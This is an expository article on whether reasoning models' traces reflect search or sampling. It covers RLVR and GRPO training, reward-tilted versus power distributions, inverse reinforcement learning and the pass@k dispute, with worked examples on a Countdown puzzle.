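# Reverse-engineering the search strategies of reasoning models from their traces

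## Reasoning traces, search algorithms and samplers

Reasoning models are language models that write out extended reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer a question. In a trace, the model often makes an attempt, writes that it has failed, returns to an earlier point and tries again. This resembles search, for which computer science has long had algorithms, so researchers have asked whether reasoning models have learned a search procedure and, if so, which one. A good answer would also help with the harder questions of what objective a model has learned in training and when it can detect that its own reasoning is going badly.

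### How developers make a reasoning model

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model can already write step-by-step solutions, but most of the solutions it learned from were finished ones. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution takes a few sentences and requires no special knowledge, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it, and most of the rest tried constructions that lead nowhere. Those failed constructions hardly appear online, although the solution is easy to find there.

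In the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls its training pipeline the de facto reference implementation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A program rewarded correct ones, either comparing the final answer with the known one or running the model's code against tests. It gave a second reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

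The algorithm that turned these rewards into learning was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each response with the others in its group. If the rewards are r₁ to r₁₆, the "advantage" of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

One arithmetic puzzle might be to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7, using each number once. If 2 of the 16 responses succeed and all 16 use the tags correctly, the format reward cancels out, and the advantage is about 2.65 for each success and about −0.38 for each failure. Training then makes the successful responses more probable and the failed ones less probable. If all 16 fail instead, every reward equals the group's mean and the puzzle contributes nothing to learning from reward. GRPO keeps the updates small by clipping the change in a response's probability at each update and penalising divergence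 from a reference model. DeepSeek set the penalty low and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which tied R1-Zero only loosely to the original base model.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a successful response opens with a false start and then corrects it, training makes both more likely, whether or not the false start helped the model reach the answer.

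Over training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in them. In one sample trace, the model squares an equation twice, reaches a quartic, breaks off with "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders. Reinforcement learning may have amplified this habit rather than created it, since Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's pretraining text included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a good deal of reasoning-like material. The released R1 also learned from thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, on which DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model before reinforcement learning because R1-Zero's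 traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

### One puzzle, four orders of search

The 3-5-7 puzzle belongs to a family called Countdown. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) uses Countdown because it requires planning and search but little mathematical knowledge, and because its search space is small enough to analyse. A trace for the puzzle might read, "5 times 7 is 35. With the 3 left over, that gives 38, 32 or 105. None of these is 26. Wait, go back. 3 times 7 is 21, and 21 plus 5 is 26."

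To describe this as a search, treat the numbers still available as a state and each arithmetic operation as a move to a new state. The states and moves together form a search tree. If the solver keeps to positive whole numbers there are nine first moves (a sum, a difference and a product for each of the three pairs), which lead to 29 final results, and only one of those is 26. The trace visits this much of the tree:

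```
3, 5, 7
├── 5 × 7 = 35, leaving 35 and 3
│   ├── 35 + 3 = 38
│   ├── 35 − 3 = 32
│   └── 35 × 3 = 105
└── 3 × 7 = 21, leaving 21 and 5
    └── 21 + 5 = 26
```

This is depth-first search. The solver follows one branch to its end and backtracks (returns to an earlier state and tries another move) only if that branch fails. Here it works out six results before it can stop.

Breadth-first search finishes each level of the tree before it starts on the next. It would write down all nine first moves, from 3 + 5 = 8 to 5 × 7 = 35, and only then combine any of them with the remaining number. If it took the branches in the same order as before, it would need thirteen results. It guarantees a solution with the fewest possible steps, but this is no advantage here because every solution takes two steps.

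Best-first search expands the state that a scoring rule, or heuristic, ranks highest. Suppose the rule ranks states by how close their largest available number is to 26. The state with 21 is 5 away and the state with 35 is 9 away, so after generating the nine first moves, the solver expands the state with 21 and finishes on the tenth result. A rule that ranked larger numbers higher would lead the solver to expand the state with 35 first, fail to reach 26 from there, and try the state with 21 next.

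Monte Carlo tree search replaces the fixed rule with experience. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, describe four phases that repeat: select a promising state, expand it with a new move, simulate from there to an end (a rollout), and pass the outcome back up the tree. In its standard form, the selection phase picks the move a from state s with the highest value of

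$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where Q is the average outcome of the move so far, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts the times the solver has chosen that move, and c sets the appetite for exploration. Say twelve rollouts have failed, four through 35 and one through each of the other eight moves. With c = 1, the move to 35 now has a value of 0.79 and every other move 1.58, so the search leaves 35 alone for a while. When it does try 21, a random finish reaches 26 one time in three.

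The short trace fits more than one of these algorithms. Depth-first search produces it, and so does best-first search with a preference for large numbers, provided the solver writes down only the branches it follows. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know how the solver ranked the moves it did not take, but a trace seldom lists those moves. They therefore need longer problems and many traces to tell the algorithms apart.

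Wei and colleagues distinguish two uses of the word "reward", which point to another difference between explicit search programs and reasoning models. In a search program, a reward guides the work on one problem without changing the model's parameters, whereas in reinforcement learning it changes the parameters and so the model's behaviour on later problems. A reasoning model solving a new puzzle no longer has the checker from its training, so if its trace is a search, the judgement that 35 is a dead end has to come from the model itself.

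### Samplers

A sampler is a procedure that draws outputs from a stated probability distribution, exactly or approximately. The simplest takes independent draws: the model answers the puzzle again and again, each time from scratch. This gives a common measure of ability, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each draw succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

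A solver that chose its two moves at random would succeed with p = 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27. Its pass@1 would be under 4%, its pass@10 about 31% and its pass@100 about 98%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for each problem, which can differ from the pass@k calculated from the average success rate. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and pass@10 of 50%, while a model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@10 of 99.9%.

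Search and sampling have different criteria for success. Suppose a base model writes ten different responses to the puzzle with equal probability, and one of them ends at the right answer, 26. A scorer, which might be a second model, gives that response 0.8 and each of the others 0.2. A search for the highest-scoring response returns 26 whenever the right response is among the candidates. A sampler is meant to draw responses in proportion to their weights in a target distribution. In the target that *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses, for example, each response's weight is its probability under the base model times its score. The right response then has weight 0.08 and the nine wrong ones have 0.18 in total, so a perfect sampler returns 26 in about 31% of its draws. The wrong answers in the other 69% are not sampling errors, because the target includes them.

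Nobody can list all the responses a language model might write, so samplers reach such a target indirectly. Metropolis–Hastings starts from one complete response y, proposes a rewrite y′, and accepts the rewrite with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(y')\,q(y \mid y')}{\pi(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where π is the target distribution and q the probability of making that proposal. Cheng and colleagues make a proposal by keeping the beginning of the current response up to a random point and letting the base model write a new continuation. The base model's probabilities then cancel, and the rule reduces to comparing scores, min(1, s(y′)/s(y)).

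Suppose the current response is "5 × 7 = 35, 35 − 3 = 32" and the sampler rewrites it from the start. One proposal in ten is the solution, 3 × 7 + 5 = 26, and the sampler always accepts it because the score goes up. When the current response is the solution, nine proposals in ten are wrong, and the sampler accepts a quarter of them (0.2/0.8). In the long run, moves to and from the solution balance, and the sampler spends 31% of its time there, as the target distribution requires. Keeping part of a response and rewriting the rest looks much like backtracking in a trace. But this sampler sometimes replaces a better answer with a worse one, which a search that keeps its best result never does, and that difference might be observable.

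Sequential Monte Carlo, whose basic form is also called particle filtering, works on many partial answers at once. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) breaks it into three operations: extend each partial answer, reweight it, and resample, which means drawing a new population in proportion to the weights. Suppose four partial answers to the puzzle have reached 21, 35, 15 and 12, with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Resampling makes on average two copies of the one at 21 and 1.2 of the one at 35, and each of the others has some chance of surviving. Beam search, the most similar search method, would always keep the best two and drop the others.

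That leftover chance matters when the scores are unreliable. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) argue that errors in the scorer affect the highest-scoring answer more than the broad region where most of the probability lies. On mathematics problems, their particle filter, guided by a learned scorer of intermediate steps, scaled 4 to 16 times better with extra computation than deterministic search. They tested a program wrapped around a language model, so their experiments don't show whether a model writing a single trace does anything similar.

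There is no sharp line between sampling and search. *Neural Particle Smoothing for Sampling from Conditional Sequence Models* (2018) describes sampling as a generalisation of maximisation, with a temperature that turns one into the other. Lowering the temperature means raising every weight to a power and rescaling. In the ten-response example, squaring the weights raises the share of 26 from 31% to 64%, and taking the fourth power raises it to 97%. Applying the same operation to the base model's own probabilities, with no scorer, gives the power distribution. A model that nearly always returns the best answer might therefore be searching or sampling from a very sharp distribution, and its final answers alone are not enough to tell which.

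One also can't easily infer the score without knowing the procedure. Cheng and colleagues tested each of four scores with procedures for optimising, sampling and voting, using a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems. No score was best in every case. A score's usefulness depended on the procedure and on whether the model was the base version or an instruction-tuned one. The same dependence makes it hard to recover a reasoning model's objective from its behaviour.

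### What a search-like trace might show

Xiang and colleagues argue that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and DeepSeek-R1 behave in ways consistent with carrying out a search inside a single stretch of text. "Consistent with" could mean at least three things here, each of which needs different evidence.

One claim is that the text has the form of a search, and the evidence for it is the text itself. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to pick out passages where the reasoning model backtracks or verifies its own results. Other researchers convert the trace into a search tree and compare its shape with what an algorithm would produce. These methods capture only what the model writes down. Early in training, the small Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues studied wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed one combination after another without comment until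 it hit the right one. A count of written checks would fall over that period even though the model was still rejecting wrong combinations.

A stronger claim is that the search determines the answer. Reading the trace can't establish this, because the model might in effect have 3 × 7 + 5 available from the start and write the detour through 35 only because training rewarded responses that contained detours. Testing the claim requires interventions, such as deleting the branch through 35, changing 21 to 22, or having the model continue many times from the word "wait", and then checking whether the final answer changes. If deleting the branch leaves the answers as they were, the model did not need it, at least on that puzzle.

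The remaining claim is that the network represents the search internally. For example, its activations just after "35" might already encode that this branch cannot reach 26, before any word of doubt appears. To test this, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that predict such a property from the activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the model uses it takes a further experiment, such as steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the activations and observe whether the model backtracks more or less often.

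One of these claims can be true when another is false. A trace can look like a search without affecting the answer, and a network could in principle weigh several branches internally and write a solution with no false starts. Comparisons with samplers do not distinguish these cases, because they measure which responses a model gives and how often, not how it produced any one trace. They give more direct evidence about the learned objective, as do experiments that change the reward or the training examples.

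Most of this work needs the full trace, which the makers of the leading proprietary models do not release. OpenAI has hidden o1's reasoning tokens since its launch, as Willison (2024) noted at the time in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. It still withholds the raw reasoning of its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, describes the thoughts users can see as summaries of the raw ones. Claude's reasoning is summarised by a different model, and no setting returns the original, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*.

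A summary can keep the main ideas of a trace but drop the attempt at 35, or merge three attempts into one, so a count of its backtracks would reflect the summariser as much as the reasoner. Outside researchers also cannot access these models' activations, or edit a hidden trace halfway through and let the model continue. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS, as *what is reasoning* illustrates, writes its reasoning as ordinary text in a separate channel before the answer. Only the companies themselves can directly check whether findings from open-weight models carry over to the strongest proprietary ones.

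## What theory predicts a reward-trained model will sample

If reinforcement learning worked perfectly, a model trained on the most common objective would sample from exactly the base model's distribution reweighted by reward. A rival account holds that training mainly sharpens the base model, making likely responses more likely whether or not they are right. The two accounts give different formulas for the probability of each response, and therefore different predictions for accuracy, diversity and pass@k.

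### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives response y, and let r(y) be its reward. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π favours responses that the base model seldom gives. The coefficient β sets the price of that drift. Without the penalty, the best π puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. With it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best π is

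$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the reward-tilted distribution. To derive it, write r(y) as β log e^{r(y)/β} and merge the two terms of the objective:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*.

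Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior. They had in mind models trained on human preferences, but the algebra is the same for any reward. It implies that even a perfectly trained model would keep giving some low-reward responses at a predictable rate, rather than always choosing the highest-reward one.

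If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, tilting multiplies the odds of success by e^{1/β}, so the β needed to reach a given accuracy depends on the base model. Dymetman (2026) calculates in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that reaching 90% accuracy requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. As β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the base model with its wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Anyone with a checker could sample from the filtered model without training by drawing from the base model until an answer passes.

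The formula is about whole responses, but it also fixes what should happen inside a trace. At each point, the ideal model's probability for a next step is proportional to the base model's probability for it times

$$1 + s\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

where s is the chance that the base model, continuing from that step, ends with a right answer. In the 3-5-7 puzzle, suppose the base model picks its second move at random and never backtracks. After 3 × 7 = 21, s is 1/3. After 5 × 7 = 35, it is zero. With β = 0.5 the factors are about 3.1 and 1, so the ideal model would lean towards 21 on its very first move, before any attempt had failed. To match the optimum exactly, a network's choices have to track the chance of success from every partial trace. The mathematics doesn't say how. A network might estimate that chance, or it might have memorised which openings tend to work.

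### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, turned the sharpening account into an explicit target, the power distribution:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha>1$$

The power distribution, proportional to π₀(y)^α, is also a reward-tilted distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, set r(y) = β(α − 1) log π₀(y). Then e^{r(y)/β} is π₀(y)^{α−1}, and multiplying by π₀(y) gives π₀(y)^α. This reward uses no checker and is higher for outputs that were already more likely under the base model.

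The power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling, though people often confuse the two. Low-temperature sampling is a standard setting that applies the same operation to each next-token distribution separately. Suppose each step of the puzzle is one token, and the base model starts with 3 × 7 = 21 with probability 0.4 and then always adds 5. Otherwise it starts with 5 × 7 = 35 and then adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. The three complete responses have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the correct one, 3 × 7 + 5, is the most likely.

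With α = 4, low-temperature sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ at the first step and opens with 21 only 16% of the time, so the most likely response becomes less likely than before. The power distribution compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and opens with 21 in 61% of draws. Karan and Du describe the difference as an exponent of sums versus a sum of exponents. At the first step, low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities of everything that could follow 35 and then raises the total to the fourth power, while the power distribution raises the probability of each complete response separately. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even when a response has only two tokens.

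Sampling from the power distribution one token at a time would therefore require correcting each token's probability for the completions that could follow it. Talwar and colleagues write this correction as the sum of those completions' probabilities, each raised to the power α. In the example, the correction is 1 after 21 and 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125 after 35. Like s in the reward-tilted case, it depends on what could come later, but it measures how concentrated the base model's continuations are, not whether they succeed.

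### Three answers

Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and two different right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Tilting with β = 0.5 multiplies each right answer's probability by e² ≈ 7.39 and then renormalises. Sharpening with α = 4 raises all three probabilities to the fourth power and then renormalises.

| | Base model | Reward-tilted, β = 0.5 | Power, α = 4 |
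|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| First right answer | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Second right answer | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 76% |
| Chance that ten draws include the second right answer | 89% | 99% | 20% |

Tilting multiplies the probabilities of the two right answers by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 2. Sharpening raises the ratio to about 5 to 1. It also raises the probability of the wrong answer, which the base model already gave most often, so accuracy falls from 50% to 13%.

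Sharpening does better when errors are scattered. If one right response has probability 0.04 and 96 wrong ones have probability 0.01 each, the power distribution with α = 4 raises accuracy from 4% to 73%. The sharpening account therefore predicts that gains depend on whether the base model's most likely response is right, and that training lowers accuracy on some problems. The tilting account predicts a gain on every problem that the base model can solve at all, but the gain is small where success is rare. With β = 0.5, a 1% success rate rises to about 7%.

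A more direct test would plot each response's log-probability under the trained model against its log-probability under the base model. If the trained model is the tilted distribution, right and wrong responses to a problem fall on two parallel lines of slope 1, with the right ones higher by 1/β. If it is the power distribution, they all fall on a single line of slope α. A combination of the two would give two parallel lines with slope greater than 1.

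Search behaviour gives another test. A correctness reward gives the same reward to a direct solution as to one that backtracks first, so tilting preserves the proportions of the two among correct responses. Suppose a base model backtracks in 10% of its responses to some problem, and succeeds in 60% of those but only 20% of the others. Backtracking responses are then 25% of its correct ones, and tilting cannot raise their overall share above 25%, however small β is. If a trained model backtracks much more than that, something other than ideal tilting has happened. Sharpening tends to favour short responses, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below one. When Talwar and colleagues trained a Qwen base model to match the power distribution closely, its responses became far too short. The responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew longer during training, so sharpening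 alone is unlikely to explain them.

The predictions for pass@k are the easiest to check. If tilting raises the success rate on every problem, pass@k can't fall for any k. But Dymetman points to growing evidence that RLVR improves pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k, sometimes to below the base model's level. Models that show this are not at the tilted optimum on the problems tested, though those are usually not the training problems, and the derivation doesn't cover new ones. Strong sharpening can cause such a fall, but so can ordinary training failures, so the fall alone doesn't show that a model has learned the power distribution. Sharpening can also raise pass@k at large k, as a mild version with α = 1.5 did in one of Talwar and colleagues' experiments.

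### Why real training may miss both

Many developers use a very weak KL penalty or none. With no penalty (β = 0), every distribution that gives only right answers has the same expected reward. In the three-answer example, a model that always gives the first right answer therefore scores as well as one that gives the two right answers in a 3 to 2 ratio. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that this tie in expected reward, combined with the randomness of training, leads to a self-reinforcing collapse onto a few right answers.

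Even without randomness, training can widen the gap between two right answers that earn the same reward. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate and normalise), and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Each right answer's score then rises at a rate proportional to its current probability. The first right answer starts out one and a half times as likely as the second, so its score initially rises one and a half times as fast. By the time accuracy reaches 98%, the ratio of their probabilities has grown from 3:2 to nearly 4:1. A language model shares its parameters across all its responses, so its probabilities will change less regularly, but the example shows how diversity can fall even when the reward doesn't favour less diversity.

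Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty contributes to mode collapse. The usual penalty is the "reverse" KL divergence, which takes the trained model as its first argument, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that it drives a model towards a single high-probability solution. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reply that this is true only when the model is too inflexible to match its target, the tilted distribution. A flexible model's diversity, they argue, depends on the target itself. If two right answers earn equal reward and the base model prefers one by 499 to 1, the target does too at every value of β, and ten samples will rarely include the other. When rewards differ, a weak penalty makes the target extremely narrow. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses that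 are equally likely under the base model more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to the reward term, which the penalty only opposes.

Dymetman built a tiny example of the inflexible case. It has 27 possible three-token sequences, and a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model, which depends on remembering the first token. Trained with β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. Another setting of the same model came almost twice as close to the filtered model, but the objective never selected it. A more flexible model that could represent the filtered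 model exactly also collapsed at small β when training began from the base model. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the problem considerably, which suggests that the path training takes also affects the result.

Real language models are far more flexible than this toy model, though for some simple checkers no model that writes token by token can match the filtered distribution. It is hard to say how much of the collapse in practice has this cause. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists other possible causes of the steady loss of entropy (the spread of a model's next-token probabilities) during RLVR, including clipped updates, reused samples, and premature confidence at a few important decision points. A model that is certain at such a point stops trying the alternatives, so it gets no further evidence about them.

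Training also stops after a finite number of steps, which keeps a model near its starting point much as a penalty would, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the exact Bayesian result still holds when early stopping replaces the penalty. The reference model may also be replaced during training, as R1-Zero's was. If each stretch of training between replacements reached its optimum, the tilts would compound, and two stretches at β = 0.5 would equal one at β = 0.25. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO may have been estimating the forward KL divergence, with the reference model first, when its designers meant the reverse. The optimum then has a different formula. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, it gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.19 and the right answers about 0.49 and 0.32. The right answers stay at 3 to 2, but the wrong one is more common than under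 ordinary tilting.

### Why behaviour does not fix an objective

Suppose researchers did find a model whose responses matched one of these distributions. They still could not simply read off its objective. Solving the tilting formula for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Any distribution that gives every response some probability is therefore optimal for some reward. The power distribution's probabilities of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 could come from a reward for likelihood, or from a faulty checker that happened to score the wrong answer highest. Halving both β and all the rewards also leaves the distribution unchanged. Saying that a model acts as if it maximised a reward is therefore uninformative unless there are limits on which rewards are allowed.

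This is an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy, meaning that many different rewards make the same observed behaviour optimal. A constant reward is the extreme case, since every behaviour maximises it.

Randomised behaviour carries more information, because it shows how strongly an agent prefers one action to another, but it is not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. Even with complete knowledge of the agent's choice probabilities π(a|s), one can pick any function v of the states and find a reward that fits:

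$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Here λ is the weight on randomness, γ is the discount on future rewards, and s′ is the next state. The choice probabilities don't fully determine the rewards, because every state has one more unknown reward than it has independent probabilities. The opening state of the 3-5-7 puzzle, for example, has nine moves and so nine unknown rewards, but its nine probabilities must sum to one, so only eight are independent. As a result, we can't tell from the choices in a reasoning trace alone whether the model values a step such as checking a sum for itself or only for the answer it leads to.

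The model may also not be pursuing a goal. GRPO, which credits all tokens of a response alike, could train a model to write "wait" after its first result because successful responses often contained that word there. On puzzles like those in training, a model with this habit might produce the same traces as one that checks because checking helps. Their traces should differ when circumstances change, for instance when the prompt states that a calculator has already confirmed the first result. A model that checks for accuracy would then have less reason to check, but a model with the habit would still write "wait".

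Cao and colleagues proved that when two agents face sufficiently different discount rates or environments, either their choices determine a shared reward up to a constant, or no single reward fits both sets of choices. For a reasoning model, the second outcome would count against the assumption that one stable objective explains its behaviour in both settings.

Researchers have so far applied inverse reinforcement learning to reasoning traces mostly to obtain rewards for training other models. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) started from expert solutions written by humans and language models. They trained a critic to tell good traces from bad ones, token by token. The good traces were the expert solutions and any traces from the model in training that reached the same answer. The bad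 ones were the model's traces with other answers and expert solutions that the researchers had corrupted. They alternated between training the critic and training the model with GRPO, using the critic's scores as the reward.

The method gave higher accuracy than directly imitating the expert traces in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 85.8% with the method and 70.1% with imitation. The learned reward also helped choose among 16 sampled answers and locate the step where a trace first went wrong.

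None of this required the learned reward to match the one the experts were pursuing, and there is little reason to think it did. A critic trained only to separate expert from model text tends to learn differences of style, so Fanconi and colleagues included some of the model's own traces among the good examples. But they labeled traces mainly by whether the final answer agreed with the expert's, so the critic may have learned what a trace with that answer looks like rather than what led the expert to write one.

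## Explicit samplers compared with reward-trained models

Both accounts in the previous section start from the base model's probabilities. If either is right, a reward-trained model should rarely find an answer that its base model could never have found, and a good sampler running on the base model should do about as well as training. Researchers have tested the first prediction by drawing hundreds of samples per problem from base and trained models, and the second by building such samplers.

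### The pass@k dispute

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that RLVR adds little. It compares trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

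The curves cross because training pushes the solve rates of individual problems towards 0% or 100%. After training, a Qwen model solved more of the Minerva problems on nearly every attempt, but there were also more that it never solved. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@50 falls from 99.5% to 50%.

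Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution. The problems that a trained model could solve on AIME 2024 were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. They then measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's tokens, and the trained model's responses were among those with the lowest perplexity under the base model. But they did this for only two problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so a few improbable but decisive tokens can have little effect on it. If the base model gives ten tokens in a 6,000-token response a probability of one in a thousand each, the response's perplexity rises by only about 1%, even though the base model would be extremely unlikely to write all ten in those places.

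Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger model's traces, did raise the whole pass@k curve above the base model's, so pass@k can detect an expansion of ability when there is one. The cause of the narrowing under RLVR is less clear. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's closed only part of the gap. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, although such a penalty might be expected to protect diversity.

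One reply is that many of the base model's late successes are lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each trace several times. By this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its lead over the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Training made little difference on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and brought no improvement on Minerva.

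Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the base model's successful traces on the AIME 2024 problems it solved least often. They found at least one sound derivation for five of the six problems they could judge. They also found the same crossing curves in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. The question remains open for AIME, because six problems are very few and the judge model used by Wen and colleagues might favor traces written in the style of the reasoning model it learned from. Wen and colleagues did check some of its hardest verdicts by hand.

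Another reply is that the average hides movement in both directions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. RLVR can therefore bring new problems within practical reach, though the base model may already have had a small chance of solving them. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Ideal reward-tilting with β = 0.5 would raise its success rate to about 0.7%, giving it an 85% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. The problem would look newly solvable even though training had only reweighted existing responses.

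*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses come mainly from problems the base model can solve, but not reliably. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no success, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the model. But coverage doesn't always shrink. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training on school arithmetic, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still concluded that the knowledge was there from the start. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides evidence against that conclusion. It found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. However, new features could support a new way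 of using old skills.

"Already present in the base model" can mean that the base model finds an answer within some number of attempts, or merely that it gives the answer a nonzero probability. The second meaning excludes almost nothing, since a language model gives nearly every text some probability. Samplers let researchers test the narrower claim that a particular reweighting of the base model, computed without any reward, performs as well as the trained model.

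### How the power sampler works

The reweighting that Karan and Du tested is the power distribution with α = 4. Nobody can compute it directly for long responses, so they used a version of Metropolis–Hastings that builds the response in blocks:

1. The base model writes 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, keeps everything before it, and has the base model rewrite the rest.
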